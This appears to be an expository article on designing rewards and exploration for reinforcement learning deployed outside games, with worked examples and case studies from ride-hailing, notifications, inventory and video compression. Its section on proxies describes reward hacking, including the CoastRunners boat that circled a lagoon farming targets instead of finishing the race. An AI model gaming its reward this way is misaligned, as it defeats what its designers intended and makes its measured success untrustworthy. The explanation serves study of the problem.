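# Reward design and exploration in reinforcement learning systems deployed outside games

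## How reinforcement learning works and what changes outside games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of some numerical reward. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, people supply examples with the right answer attached. A reinforcement learner instead gets only a number after it acts, and that number may depend more on a choice made fifty steps earlier than on the latest one. Many of the field's best-known results came from games, from Atari titles to Go, and engineers now use the same methods on vehicles, language models, advertising auctions and cooling plants. Choosing the reward and letting the system try things are both much harder outside games.

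### States, actions, rewards and returns

At each step, the system observes a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. The rule for choosing actions is called the policy. It is usually a neural network and may assign probabilities to several actions instead of selecting one. For a delivery van, the state might include its position, the time and the parcels on board. The action is the road to take, the reward is the money earned in the next hour, and the next state includes the van's position and remaining parcels at the end of that hour.

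The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, here a three-hour shift. Suppose that the city-centre route gives a reward of 10 in the first hour and 2 in each of the next two, because the van sits in traffic, while the ring road gives 4, then 6, then 6. The sums are 14 and 16, so the ring road is better. Most methods, however, give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is low enough, the city-centre route is better.

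| Discount factor γ | Return, city centre | Return, ring road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 13.42 | 14.26 |
| 0.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 |

The routes tie at a γ of about 0.82. Only the discount factor changes from row to row, and the designer chooses it, so it is as much a part of the stated goal as the reward is. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule of thumb that a system with discount factor γ looks ahead on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps. At ten decisions a second and a γ of 0.95, that comes to two seconds, which seems short for a car approaching a junction. Discounting also favours speed. With a γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the system reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

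Returns vary from day to day, so most methods work with value, the average return a policy earns from a given state. Suppose roadworks block the ring road one day in four and cut its later earnings from 6 an hour to 2. With γ at 0.9, the ring road returns 14.26 on a good day and 7.42 on a bad one. Its value is therefore 12.55, below the city centre's 13.42. The van has to drive the ring road repeatedly to estimate this value, because one trip doesn't show how common the bad days are.

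### Bandit problems and logged data

The van's problem is sequential because the road it takes now determines where it will be in an hour. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, an action affects the immediate reward but not later situations. In Murphy's example of online advertising, the state is the page a visitor is reading, the action is the advert shown, and the reward is a click. The choice of advert does not affect who visits next. This makes learning much easier because each reward results from exactly one action.

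Real problems are not always clearly bandit problems or full reinforcement learning problems. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical challenges, compares clinical trials with health apps. A trial that assigns each new patient one treatment fits the bandit description. An app that decides several times a day whether to send the same person a prompt probably does not, because a prompt that annoys the person today makes tomorrow's easier to ignore. Designers sometimes shorten the learning horizon anyway, accepting a bias towards quick results so that their estimates stabilise with less data.

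Problems also differ in where the experience comes from. A system can learn from its own actions, or it can learn offline, training only on logged records of the situations, actions and outcomes that an earlier policy produced. That policy is often the incumbent, meaning the controller, rule or model already in use. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes the usual sequence, in which engineers train a policy on the incumbent's logs, run it, train the next policy on the data it generates, and repeat. The owners of a system usually require some minimum performance before they let a new policy run on it, so the quality of the policy trained on old logs often decides whether the project continues.

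Logs contain outcomes only for actions that somebody took. If no driver ever used the ring road at eight in the morning, the logs can't show how well that route works at that hour. If the incumbent policy chose partly at random, and engineers know the probability with which it chose each logged action (the propensity), they can use importance weights to correct for how often it chose some actions over others. Even then, the estimates become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the old one.

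### How a policy improves

Some methods estimate the value of every action and then take the best. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters θ directly, by following the slope of its average return J(θ):

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

Here τ is one episode, R(τ) is its return, E is the average over episodes, and π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t. Training raises the probability of the actions in each episode in proportion to that episode's return, so actions from high-return episodes become more likely relative to the others.

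The estimate is noisy because a good return raises the probability of every action in the episode, including the bad ones. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from the return, such as the value of the state, so that only better-than-expected outcomes raise an action's probability. A baseline doesn't help with actions the policy never takes, because the sum includes only actions it took and so contains no information about what the others would have led to.

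### Exploration

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to learn what they lead to. A purely greedy learner does not explore and always takes the action with the highest estimated value so far.

Suppose the van chooses each morning between road A, which gets it there on time on 90% of days, and road B, which does so on 70%. The learner starts without these figures and estimates each road's on-time rate as (on-time days + 1) / (days driven + 2), which is 0.5 before any driving. It is greedy, meaning that it always picks the road with the higher estimate. A coin toss settles the first morning, and in any later tie the van keeps to its current road. If the coin picks B and the van arrives on time, the estimate for B rises to 0.67 while A stays at 0.5, so the van takes B again. If the van keeps taking B, the estimate for B settles near 0.7 over the months. This is accurate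 but doesn't lead the van to A, because the estimate for A stays at 0.5 until the van drives it. The van leaves B only if late days at some point outnumber on-time days, which has a probability of 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. Half of all learners start on B and 4/7 of those never leave it, so two in seven greedy learners never drive the better road.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated a similar case ten thousand times in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Their greedy algorithm also sometimes stuck permanently with a worse option after a lucky start.

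Four rules for exploring are in common use.

An epsilon-greedy agent usually takes the action it estimates to be best and, with a small probability ε, picks one at random. This strategy is easy to add to almost any method, but the agent keeps trying actions that have already proved bad.

Added noise suits actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle or a valve setting. The system changes the policy's output by a small random amount, so its trials stay close to current behaviour. This limits both the damage they can do and what the system can learn from them.

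An agent using optimism under uncertainty scores each action by its upper confidence bound, the top of the plausible range for its expected reward, and takes the action with the highest score. An action with few trials has a wide range, which raises its score and makes the agent more likely to try it. The range narrows as results come in.

Thompson sampling, which was proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, draws a success rate for each action from the current probability distribution for that rate, then takes the action with the highest draw. Each action's chance of being picked therefore equals the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

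The difference between epsilon-greedy choice and Thompson sampling matters most when some options are well understood and others are not. Russo and colleagues consider three actions. The first has a success rate of about 0.6 over a thousand trials, the second about 0.4 over a thousand, and the third about 0.4 over only a few. Epsilon-greedy choice splits its random trials equally among all three, although the second action has almost no chance of being best. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively.

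### Proxies and reward hacking

Everything so far takes the reward as given. In practice, designers can seldom measure what they want, so they reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A van rewarded for each parcel scanned as delivered gets the same reward if it leaves the parcel at the wrong door. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

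The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as a proxy for finishing the race. Players score by hitting targets along the course. The system found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never completed the course.

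The points for targets acted as what DeepMind (2020) calls reward shaping, which is extra reward for steps on the way to a goal. This extra reward can change which policy is best. Judged by the reward it received, the system did nothing wrong. It had to find the lagoon by chance before it could exploit it. Systems need exploration to find good behaviour, but they also find the flaws in their reward through it.

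*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 conference paper, defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy's return while lowering the return that the designers care about. When all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference. This result establishes that harmful policies exist, but not whether training will reach them. When the set of policies is finite, safe and useful proxies do exist. For someone deploying a system, the practical question is how far training is likely to move the policy from the behaviour that made the proxy look sensible.

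### What games supply

A game offers an exact score, resets on demand, unlimited trials and harmless failure. CoastRunners shows that an exact score can still be the wrong one, but in chess or Go winning is the goal. Resets let the system replay a situation any number of times. Murphy notes how many trials a system can use: Agent57, which beat human scores on all 57 games of a standard Atari benchmark, needed 80 billion frames, or about forty years of play at the console's sixty frames a second. A later method cut this to 200 million frames, or about 39 days. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls this situation "simulator omnipotence", in which researchers own the process that generates their data and can produce millions more episodes at almost no cost.

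Some tasks that look like the real world also have this advantage. Gazi and colleagues discuss the system that beat champion human players of Gran Turismo, a realistic racing simulator. It could crash as often as it needed to in training. Its developers then froze the policy, which kept working because the cars, controls and rules stayed the same from race to race. A system learning to drive on real roads can't crash freely, and the conditions it faces keep changing.

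In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine challenges of using reinforcement learning in the real world. The table follows the order of a longer study, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), and takes most of its examples from that study's discussion of robots, healthcare and recommender systems.

| Challenge | Example |
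|---|---|
| Learning on the live system from few samples | Robot time is expensive |
| Long or unknown delays | A treatment takes months to show an effect |
| Very many possible states and actions | A recommender chooses among millions of items |
| Limits the system must never or rarely break | Maximum doses and patients' allergies |
| Partly hidden or changing conditions | Nobody can observe what a user is thinking |
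| Several goals, or a poorly specified one | Engagement, revenue, diversity and fairness at once |
| Little time to choose an action | A recommendation is due within milliseconds |
| Training from fixed logs | Past health records, with no chance to experiment |
| Policies that operators can understand | Doctors must judge a suggested treatment |

Most of these affect either the reward or exploration, but delay affects both and is easy to underestimate. If the goal is to improve a patient's heart health in six months, a system that waits for that result learns almost nothing in the meantime. Its designers therefore reward a proxy they can measure sooner, such as today's step count.

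The 2020 study also tested how much the challenges matter. The researchers trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time for 30,000 episodes each on simulated tasks such as walking, adding the challenges one at a time and then together. Even mild versions of the challenges, when combined, made both algorithms fail quickly. Because the tasks were simulated and the algorithms are now old, the result is weak evidence about what current systems can do. It is better evidence that difficulties that look manageable individually can be much worse in combination, and a deployed system usually faces several at once.

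Gazi and colleagues, writing in 2026 about systems that interact with people, reduce the list to two problems: too little interaction with the real environment, and an environment that changes so much between deployments that engineers must revise the learning algorithm. HeartSteps, an app that prompts people to walk, illustrates both. Its first deployment served sedentary adults in the American Midwest, the next two served adults with high blood pressure in the Northwest, and the fourth served adults with obesity in the Southwest. The app makes only a few decisions a day for each person, and someone who tires of badly timed prompts can delete it, which ends the experiment for that person. Pooling data across users helps, but it pulls each person's policy towards what suits the average user.

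According to the survey, theory may also be of limited help here. Researchers usually judge exploration rules by regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. In a real deployment nobody knows the best policy, so nobody can measure regret. A rule with good long-run guarantees may still do very badly in the early weeks, and a health app may have only those weeks.

Driving, language and industrial or commercial optimisation each lack something different that games provide. Driving developers can build simulators that reset as often as needed, but real failures injure people and no single score captures good driving. A language model can easily write and discard any number of practice answers, but it has no score unless a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or code. Elsewhere, developers often rely on reward models, which are networks trained to predict human judgements.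 In optimisation, an electricity bill or an auction's revenue gives a fairly exact number, but often no good simulator exists, as Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe about data-centre cooling, so the system has to learn from the one live plant or market that its owners depend on.

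## Deciding whether a problem suits reinforcement learning

A team that lacks an exact score, free resets or a safe way to fail should first ask whether it needs reinforcement learning. A predictive model, a bandit method or a well-tuned rule is usually cheaper to build and easier to check. Most of the decision depends on four questions, and a clear "no" to any of them usually favours a simpler method.

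### Four questions to ask before training

A problem needs reinforcement learning only if present actions change later situations. For example, a driver who takes a passenger to the airport is at the airport half an hour later and can serve only the people there. If actions don't affect later situations, the team has a bandit problem and needs only simpler methods.

A problem is better suited to reinforcement learning when decisions are frequent and the system logs them in usable form. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti et al., 2018) describes Facebook's platform for applied reinforcement learning, where many datasets grow by tens of millions of samples a day. Each record holds the state, the action, the probability that the system would choose that action, the outcomes, and the record's place in a sequence. It can also list the other available actions, so that the learner does not plan around unavailable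 ones. Outcomes may arrive hours or days after the decision, so product teams attach a key to each record and use it to join the outcomes to the decision later.

Whether a problem suits reinforcement learning depends partly on how much harm a mistake can do. A badly chosen notification annoys one person, while an error in a ride-hailing company's matching system affects every driver and rider in a city at once. Engineers can limit the harm by exposing only a small share of traffic to the learner, or by keeping a trusted program between the learner and the real system. If they can do neither, the learner has to train on logs or in simulation.

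Whether a problem suits reinforcement learning depends partly on how much the existing method could be improved. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, give an example from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Driver A is 3 minutes from the first rider and 10 from the second, while driver B is 2 minutes from the first and 5 from the second. Sending the nearest available driver to each rider in turn takes 2 + 10 = 12 minutes of total pickup time. Waiting a moment and matching both riders together takes 3 + 5 = 8. That saving requires no learning, so the fair comparison for reinforcement learning is with joint matching, which still doesn't account for where each trip leaves the driver.

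Back's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning* based a different list in 2021 on two early adoptions, trade execution at JPMorgan and data-centre cooling at Google. Both had dynamics that engineers could simulate, a goal that could be expressed as a single number, and safety limits. The evidence for Google's simulator is weak, because the company had not disclosed how it built its learning environment and Back had to assume that it used an existing neural-network model. Gauci and colleagues say that applied teams rarely have a simulator, and their own systems learned from live data. A simulator helps a great deal, but frequent decisions and mistakes that do little harm can make up for the lack of one.

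### Two checks on the data

Whether a problem is sequential depends partly on what engineers logged, since the learner has access to nothing else. Gauci and colleagues found that engineers new to the field can easily prepare data that does not describe a sequential problem, then waste time tuning the algorithm or run a live test that harms the product. Horizon therefore includes a tool that checks the data before training.

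The tool trains a neural network on the data the learner will use. Given a state and an action, the network predicts a probability distribution over next states and rewards. To find how much a feature matters, the tool replaces it with its average value and measures how much the network's error rises.

One check is whether the current state and the action help to predict the next state. If no feature of the current state helps, the records do not form a sequence and the team has an ordinary prediction problem. If state features help but the action does not, the actions have no visible influence on how situations change, and the team should reconsider which actions it offers.

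The other check is whether at least one state feature both responds to actions and predicts reward. The tool varies the actions in the data and records how much the predicted next state changes. It uses a separate network, which predicts only rewards, to identify the features that predict them. If no feature meets both conditions, actions don't affect later rewards, and the team has a bandit problem.

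Suppose a notification system records these three features:

| State feature | Responds to sending? | Predicts reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | No | Yes, people tap more in the evening |
| Type of the last notification sent | Yes | No |
| Notifications received in the past day | Yes | Yes, people tire of them |

With only the first two features, the data fail the second check and the problem looks like a bandit. Adding the third feature shows that the problem is sequential. The people are the same in both cases, so a failed check can mean that the log is missing a relevant feature.

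The checks have other limitations. If two features carry the same information, removing either one barely raises the error, so both look unimportant. The network's predictions are also unreliable for actions that the old policy seldom took. Gauci and colleagues describe the checks as heuristics that caught many badly defined problems, but they give no count or error rate.

### Sending or dropping a notification

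Facebook's earlier system for push notifications predicted the probability of a click and of a "meaningful interaction", combined them into a weighted score, and filtered candidates by that score. The score did not account for effects that appear long after the decision, or for how much sending a notification changes what the user does. For example, somebody who opens the app ten times a day will probably click, but would have come back anyway.

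The replacement treats the candidates for one person as a sequence. The state describes the person and the candidate notification, and the action is to send or drop it. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a charge for each notification sent. A network estimates Q(send) and Q(drop), the expected return after each action, and the policy sends if

sigmoid(Q(send) − Q(drop)) ≥ threshold,

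where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a frequent user with Q(send) = 4.9 and Q(drop) = 5.0, and an occasional user with 1.6 and 1.0. The sigmoid gives 0.475 for the first and 0.646 for the second. With a threshold of 0.5, only the occasional user gets a notification, although the frequent user may well be likelier to click.

A separate controller adjusts the threshold to keep the share of notifications sent close to that of the old system. The learner therefore mostly determines which notifications go out and has little effect on how many. This limits the damage from a bad estimate and makes it less likely that any improvement comes merely from sending more.

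The first version learned from the old system's logs and performed about as well as the old system at the start of a live test. It began to outperform the old system as Facebook retrained it daily on data from its own decisions, which included some exploration. Gauci and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of offline learning, in which a network assigns unrealistic values to actions that rarely appear in the logs. They report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but give no figures. The new policy replaced the old one for certain types of notification. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of looking ahead, because the new system also had a different objective, fresh data and exploration.

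### Handing over one number: DiDi's dispatcher

Facebook's policy made the decision itself, within limits, but the ride-hailing company DiDi gave its learner less control. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispatcher that pools open requests and free drivers every two seconds and gives each possible pair a weight. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, then finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight. The learner supplies only V(s), the value of having a driver at location s, measured in the discounted fares the driver can expect from there. It keeps one number for each cell of the map, starting at zero.

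After a match, the system updates the value of the driver's current location:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ p(r + γV(s′)) + (1 − p)γV(s) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ the destination, γ the discount factor and α the step size. A separate model uses past trips to estimate p, the probability that the trip goes ahead. With probability 1 − p somebody cancels, and the driver earns nothing and stays put. The update uses p instead of actual outcomes because reporting every outcome to the learner fast enough would be difficult at DiDi's scale. The fare is a running average for the area, which keeps a brief promotion from distorting the map.

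Suppose a driver at a station worth 20 could take a fare of 12 to the city centre, which is worth 30. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, the learning rate α be 0.1, and the probability p that the trip isn't cancelled be 0.8. The error term in the update is 0.8 × (12 + 0.9 × 30) + 0.2 × (0.9 × 20) − 20 = 14.8, so the station's value rises by 1.48 to 21.48. If the update ignored cancellations, the value would rise to 21.9. An idle driver slightly lowers the location's value, because the reward is zero and the discount still applies.

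The learned values enter the matcher through the weight of each pair:

E = p [ w₁ · fare* + w₂ · (γV(s′) − V(s))* − w₃ · pickup distance* ]

The system rescales each starred quantity by subtracting a running average, dividing by the running spread and applying the sigmoid, so that fares, location values and distances all lie between 0 and 1. DiDi tuned the weights w in a simulator, separately for the start and end of the day. In one large city, w₁ went from 0.76 at the start of the day to 0.19 at the end, w₂ from 0.24 to 0.81, and w₃ from 0.22 to 0.55.

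Suppose the driver at the station also has a second option, a fare of 18 to an outlying district worth only 10. Fares average 12 with a spread of 6, changes in location value average −2 with a spread of 9, and both pickups are an average distance away.

| | Trip to the centre | Trip to the outskirts |
|---|---|---|
| Fare (rescaled) | 12 (0.50) | 18 (0.73) |
| Change in location value (rescaled) | 7 (0.73) | −11 (0.27) |
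| Weight at the start of the day | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Weight at the end of the day | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The top-left weight, for example, is 0.8 × (0.76 × 0.50 + 0.24 × 0.73 − 0.22 × 0.50) = 0.36. The trip with the bigger fare gets the higher weight in the morning, and the trip with the better destination gets it in the evening. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues attribute this shift to the quality of the map, which is based on few trips early in the day. In a full batch the algorithm maximises the total weight, so this driver could still get the lower-weighted trip if a second driver suited the higher-weighted one much better.

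The dispatcher does not make random matches to explore. Riders' requests already take drivers all over the city, and every trip or idle spell updates the map. The team designed a bandit method that would try different cut-offs for matches likely to fall through, but left it out of the large-scale system because the infrastructure could not easily supply it with live results.

DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, switching between the learned dispatcher and the usual short-sighted one every three hours. Splitting drivers or riders into two groups would not have worked, because a better spread of drivers helps both groups. Driver income rose by 1.342% on average, weighted by the number of calls.

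| City | Population | Calls (millions) | Driver income | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | 4.46 | +1.977% | +0.260% |
| II | High | 6.08 | +1.255% | +0.680% |
| IV | Medium | 1.04 | +0.279% | +0.453% |
| V | Low | 0.47 | −0.739% | −0.822% |
| VI | Low | 0.19 | +0.145% | −1.102% |

The two largest cities account for 86% of the calls, so the average is a poor guide to the others. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that where drivers and riders are sparse, a short-sighted matcher already does about as well as possible. That is plausible, but they give no margins of error, and the results for the small cities could be noise.

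The gain in the large cities is probably an underestimate. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, nearly as long as one DiDi block. After full deployment in one city, the estimated improvement relative to 36 others was about 5.3% on an undisclosed mix of measures. This is weaker evidence, since it covers one city for a short time and seasonal changes may have contributed.

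Lyft also uses learned estimates of driver value to set the weights in an existing matcher. In tests across its cities in 2021, requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%, and the company estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues used a simple weighted sum to estimate the values because they considered a neural network too opaque for such a critical system. The project still took almost two years. An early version overlooked some complications of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a fair number of cases.

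### What deployed learners control

A narrow remit is common among documented deployments.

| Deployment | What the learner controls | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Sending or dropping, for some types | Keeps the volume near its old level |
| DiDi and Lyft dispatch | The value of a driver's position | Matches drivers to riders |
| YouTube recommendations | One of several shortlists of videos | Ranks the videos and builds the page |
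| Meta advert bidding | A couple of dozen parameters of a bidding formula | Computes each bid from the formula |
| Alibaba inventory | Target stock levels | Subtracts stock already held or ordered |
| China Lodging Group hotels | The average discount | Divides rooms among rate classes |
| YouTube video compression | A compression setting for each frame | Encodes the video |
| Trane building cooling (live trials) | Setpoints and on-off switches | Tracks the setpoints and takes over if no action looks safe |

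This arrangement preserves rules the company already trusts, and engineers can switch the learner off without rebuilding everything else. It also limits what the learner can achieve. Azagirre and colleagues point out that even if Lyft's system learns that drivers are valuable in central New York, it can't move any there unless riders want to go that way. The table also favors successful projects, since companies have little reason to publish failed ones.

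### When good rules already exist

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?* (Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues, 2018) tested a deep reinforcement learning algorithm called A3C on three classic inventory problems. A3C roughly matched good heuristics but did not beat the best of them, even though inventory control looks ideal for reinforcement learning. An order placed today affects stock for weeks, the costs are exact, and a simulator can generate unlimited demand data.

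In the first problem, customers who find the shelf empty leave. In six versions small enough to solve exactly, A3C's costs were 3.0% to 6.7% above the optimum. A capped base-stock rule, which tops stock up to a fixed target but limits the size of each order, had costs 0.2% to 1.5% above it. In the second problem, a firm can buy from a slow, cheap supplier or a fast, expensive one. A3C came within 2% of the optimum, but a specialised rule again did better in every version.

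Finding good settings took about 3,000 training runs of roughly 24 processor-hours each, whereas a computer can optimise the heuristics' one to three parameters in seconds or minutes. The runs cost about $2,500, which is trivial for a large retailer, so the labour and the unreliability matter more. Some runs produced policies that never ordered anything or piled up stock without limit. However, the settings the researchers found needed little change for other problems.

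The third problem, in which one warehouse supplies ten shops, is more encouraging. A3C cut costs by about 9% and 12% in two versions of the problem, compared with fixed stock targets. However, fixed targets are a weak baseline, and a method from 1997 had already saved around 10%. Here too the learner's choices were limited, as it set only a target for the warehouse and one shared by all the shops.

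A3C also performed best when deliveries in the first problem took a long time. It had learned to alternate between orders of four and five units, whereas the simplest rule had to order the same whole number every time. The researchers then wrote a rule that picks four or five at random in the right proportion, and it performed as well as A3C. A team may therefore benefit from training a learner that it never deploys, if the learned policy suggests a better rule.

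By the time Gijsbrechts and colleagues published the journal version in 2022, newer algorithms were less sensitive to their settings, so the tuning effort was partly due to A3C. The strong performance of the old rules did not depend on that choice of algorithm. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) also interprets the result as parity with common heuristics, and describes other work that uses what people know about inventory. If a firm's orders change its stock but not its customers' demand, engineers can replay past demand against any ordering policy and calculate the policy's cost directly. They can often calculate how that cost changes with the policy's parameters too, which removes much of the need for trial and error.

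The classic heuristics do well under standard assumptions, such as steady demand patterns, costs proportional to order size, and fixed delivery times. Gijsbrechts and colleagues think reinforcement learning is more promising where those assumptions fail and no good heuristic is known. Alibaba's inventory system, which now covers all products on its Tmall marketplace, combines the two approaches by using a neural network to set the stock target in a classical ordering rule.

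## Turning business goals into a reward

A learner maximises one number, but the company that deploys it usually wants several things. The most common solution is to use a weighted sum of the aims, as Facebook's Horizon does with its product metrics. This works if the company can say how much of one aim it would give up for another.

### An exchange rate between stockouts and stock

Alibaba's inventory system, DeepStock, has to balance the risk of running out of stock against the money tied up in holding more. Textbook inventory models assign one cost to each unit of demand the shop can't meet and another to each unit left over. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao et al., 2026) explains that these costs are hard to set in practice, particularly because a shop that has run out can't observe how much more it would have sold.

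Alibaba therefore uses two other measures. The stockout rate is the percentage of days that end with no stock. The turnover time is the average stock at the end of the day divided by average daily sales, which is roughly how many days a unit waits before somebody buys it. When Alibaba trained the policies, it treated a one-point cut in the stockout rate as worth about two days of turnover time. The quantity to minimise is therefore

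score = 2 × stockout rate (in percentage points) + turnover time (in days).

Suppose policy A runs out of stock on 5% of days and has a turnover time of 30 days, while policy B runs out on 3% of days and has a turnover time of 33 days. If each percentage point of days out of stock adds two days to the score, A scores 40 and B scores 39, so B is slightly better because its score is lower. If each point added only one day, the scores would be 35 and 36, and A would be better.

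The exchange rate also matters for real policies. Alibaba tested several versions on the records of 5,000 products from February to April 2025. The table compares three of them with the version Alibaba preferred, which used a reinforcement learning algorithm called DDPG.

| Version | Stockout rate (points) | Turnover time (days) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, network outputs the order | +10.10 | +6.13 | +26.3 |
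| DDPG, network outputs a target stock level | +6.03 | +6.46 | +18.5 |
| Direct calculation, network outputs a target stock level | +2.18 | −2.81 | +1.6 |

The direct calculation, which computes improvements from past demand instead of using trial and error, kept almost three days less stock than the preferred version but ran out more often. It would have been the better choice if Alibaba had considered avoiding one percentage point of stockouts worth less than about 1.3 days of extra stock.

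Turnover time is also hard to use as a reward because it is a ratio over a whole period, so it doesn't divide neatly among individual orders. An order typically takes five or seven days to arrive. As an approximation, Alibaba assigns each order the turnover time calculated from the day it arrives until the next order arrives.

### How a stock target guides exploration

In a standard set-up, the network outputs the size of the order. DeepStock's network instead sets the target in a base-stock rule:

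order = max(target − stock held or on its way, 0).

Suppose an untrained network outputs 80, 60 and 90 on three successive ordering days, and the shop sells 20 units between orders. If the outputs are order sizes, total stock after each order is 80, 120 and 190. If they are target stock levels, the orders are 80, 0 and 50, and total stock is 80, 60 and 90. The outputs are equally random in both cases, but ordering up to a target stops bad orders from piling up, so the learner spends its trials on more sensible stock levels.

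In simulations, Xie and colleagues found that the rule kept stock within a narrower range. The learner encountered each stock level more often, and its value estimates settled sooner. The rule also reduced tuning. Without it, DDPG needed 17 combinations of training settings to beat the direct calculation, and another algorithm, PPO, needed 32. With the rule, they needed 11 and 7. One trial on Alibaba's data takes about 24 hours, so this saves considerable time. The rule still allows any order, because the network receives the current stock as input and could learn to raise its target accordingly.

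The preferred version also constrains the network to output multipliers for recent sales and forecast demand, which determine the target. This lets one network handle both products that sell 10 units a week and products that sell 10,000. A bad trial order costs no money because all the exploration takes place in replays of past demand, with estimates filled in for days when a product ran out.

In July 2024, Alibaba piloted the system on 10% of its imported products. These products' stockout rate fell by 0.83% and their turnover time by 9.53 days, relative to the other 90%. However, Alibaba had picked products with problems and plenty of room to improve. Such products often recover somewhat anyway, so the results probably overstate the system's benefit.

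In April 2025, Alibaba extended the system to all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. This left few products for comparison, so the company simulated what the old system would have done that month, using the delivery times that actually occurred. Turnover time was one day shorter than in the simulation for imports and two days shorter for domestic products, with no clear difference in stockouts. It fell by about four days for the best-selling domestic products and by 0.64 days for the slowest-selling ones. Alibaba estimates that this reduced its inventory by 350 million yuan, saving about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. These figures are more believable than the pilot's, although they depend on the simulation. By October 2025, the rollout was complete and covered more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

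### A limit that a penalty could not enforce

A weighted sum allows every goal to be traded against the others, but some goals are limits that must be met. In video compression, for example, the encoder must choose how strongly to compress each frame to get the best picture quality while keeping the whole video under a target bitrate (data per second). The problem is sequential because bits used on an early, static scene are not available for a fast one later.

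The obvious reward for a video compression system is picture quality minus a penalty for exceeding the target bitrate. Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, argue that no single penalty suits every video and target. A penalty strong enough to keep a sports clip within its target could make the system leave most of the bit budget for an interview unused. They also tested a version that adjusted the penalty during training. Even after repeated tuning, it came within 5% of the target in only 0.68% of cases. It usually used far too few bits, but in about a quarter of cases it exceeded the target by more than 5%.

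DeepMind's system, MuZero-RC, has no penalty to tune. For each pair of video and target, it stores a running average of the quality and the overshoot in its own past attempts. After a new attempt, it receives a reward of 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, according to this rule:

- If the new attempt or the past average exceeds the target, the new attempt wins if its overshoot is no larger than the average.
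- If both are within the target, the new attempt wins if its quality is at least as good as the average.

Here are three invented cases with a target of 500 kilobits per second. Quality is in decibels, and higher is better.

| Past average | New attempt | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 520 kilobits, quality 38.0 | 510 kilobits, quality 37.5 | 1, because the overshoot is smaller |
| 495 kilobits, quality 37.5 | 498 kilobits, quality 37.8 | 1, because both meet the target and quality is better |
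| 495 kilobits, quality 37.5 | 505 kilobits, quality 39.0 | −1, because the new attempt exceeds the target |

The system therefore learns first to meet the target and then to improve quality. The average it has to beat rises as it improves. Difficult videos don't need a special setting because the system compares each attempt only with earlier attempts at the same video and target. But it must encode each video several times at each target before the average is reliable, which could take a lot of computation with a very large training set.

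Mandhane and colleagues compared two variants with the standard controller in libvpx, an open-source encoder, on 3,062 five-second clips. The augmented variant also gives the system some reward for using fewer bits when it can't improve quality.

| | Standard controller | MuZero-RC | Augmented MuZero-RC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases over the target | 64.0% | 20.3% | 16.1% |
| Cases more than 5% over | 6.1% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
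| Bitrate saved at equal quality | – | 4.72% | 6.28% |

Even the better variant exceeded the target in about one case in six. That rate is acceptable for bitrate, where small overshoots do little harm, but the same reward would be a poor way to enforce comfort limits in a building's cooling system.

The savings also depend on the measure of quality. The 6.28% saving uses the signal-to-noise measure that the system learned to maximise. On VMAF, a measure of perceived quality, the saving was only 1.88%, so part of the gain is specific to the proxy and may not be visible to viewers.

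DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average bitrate reduction of 4% on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. The offline test's 6.28% came from different videos and conditions, so the difference between the two figures does not measure how much performance fell after launch. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune (2022) that the system was in use on most YouTube videos.

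### Rewards that move with the number of visitors

A reward can also be too noisy to learn from. Tmall's pricing system sets each product's price once a day, and its goal is long-term revenue. The day's revenue is the obvious reward, but it depends heavily on how many people visit the product's page.

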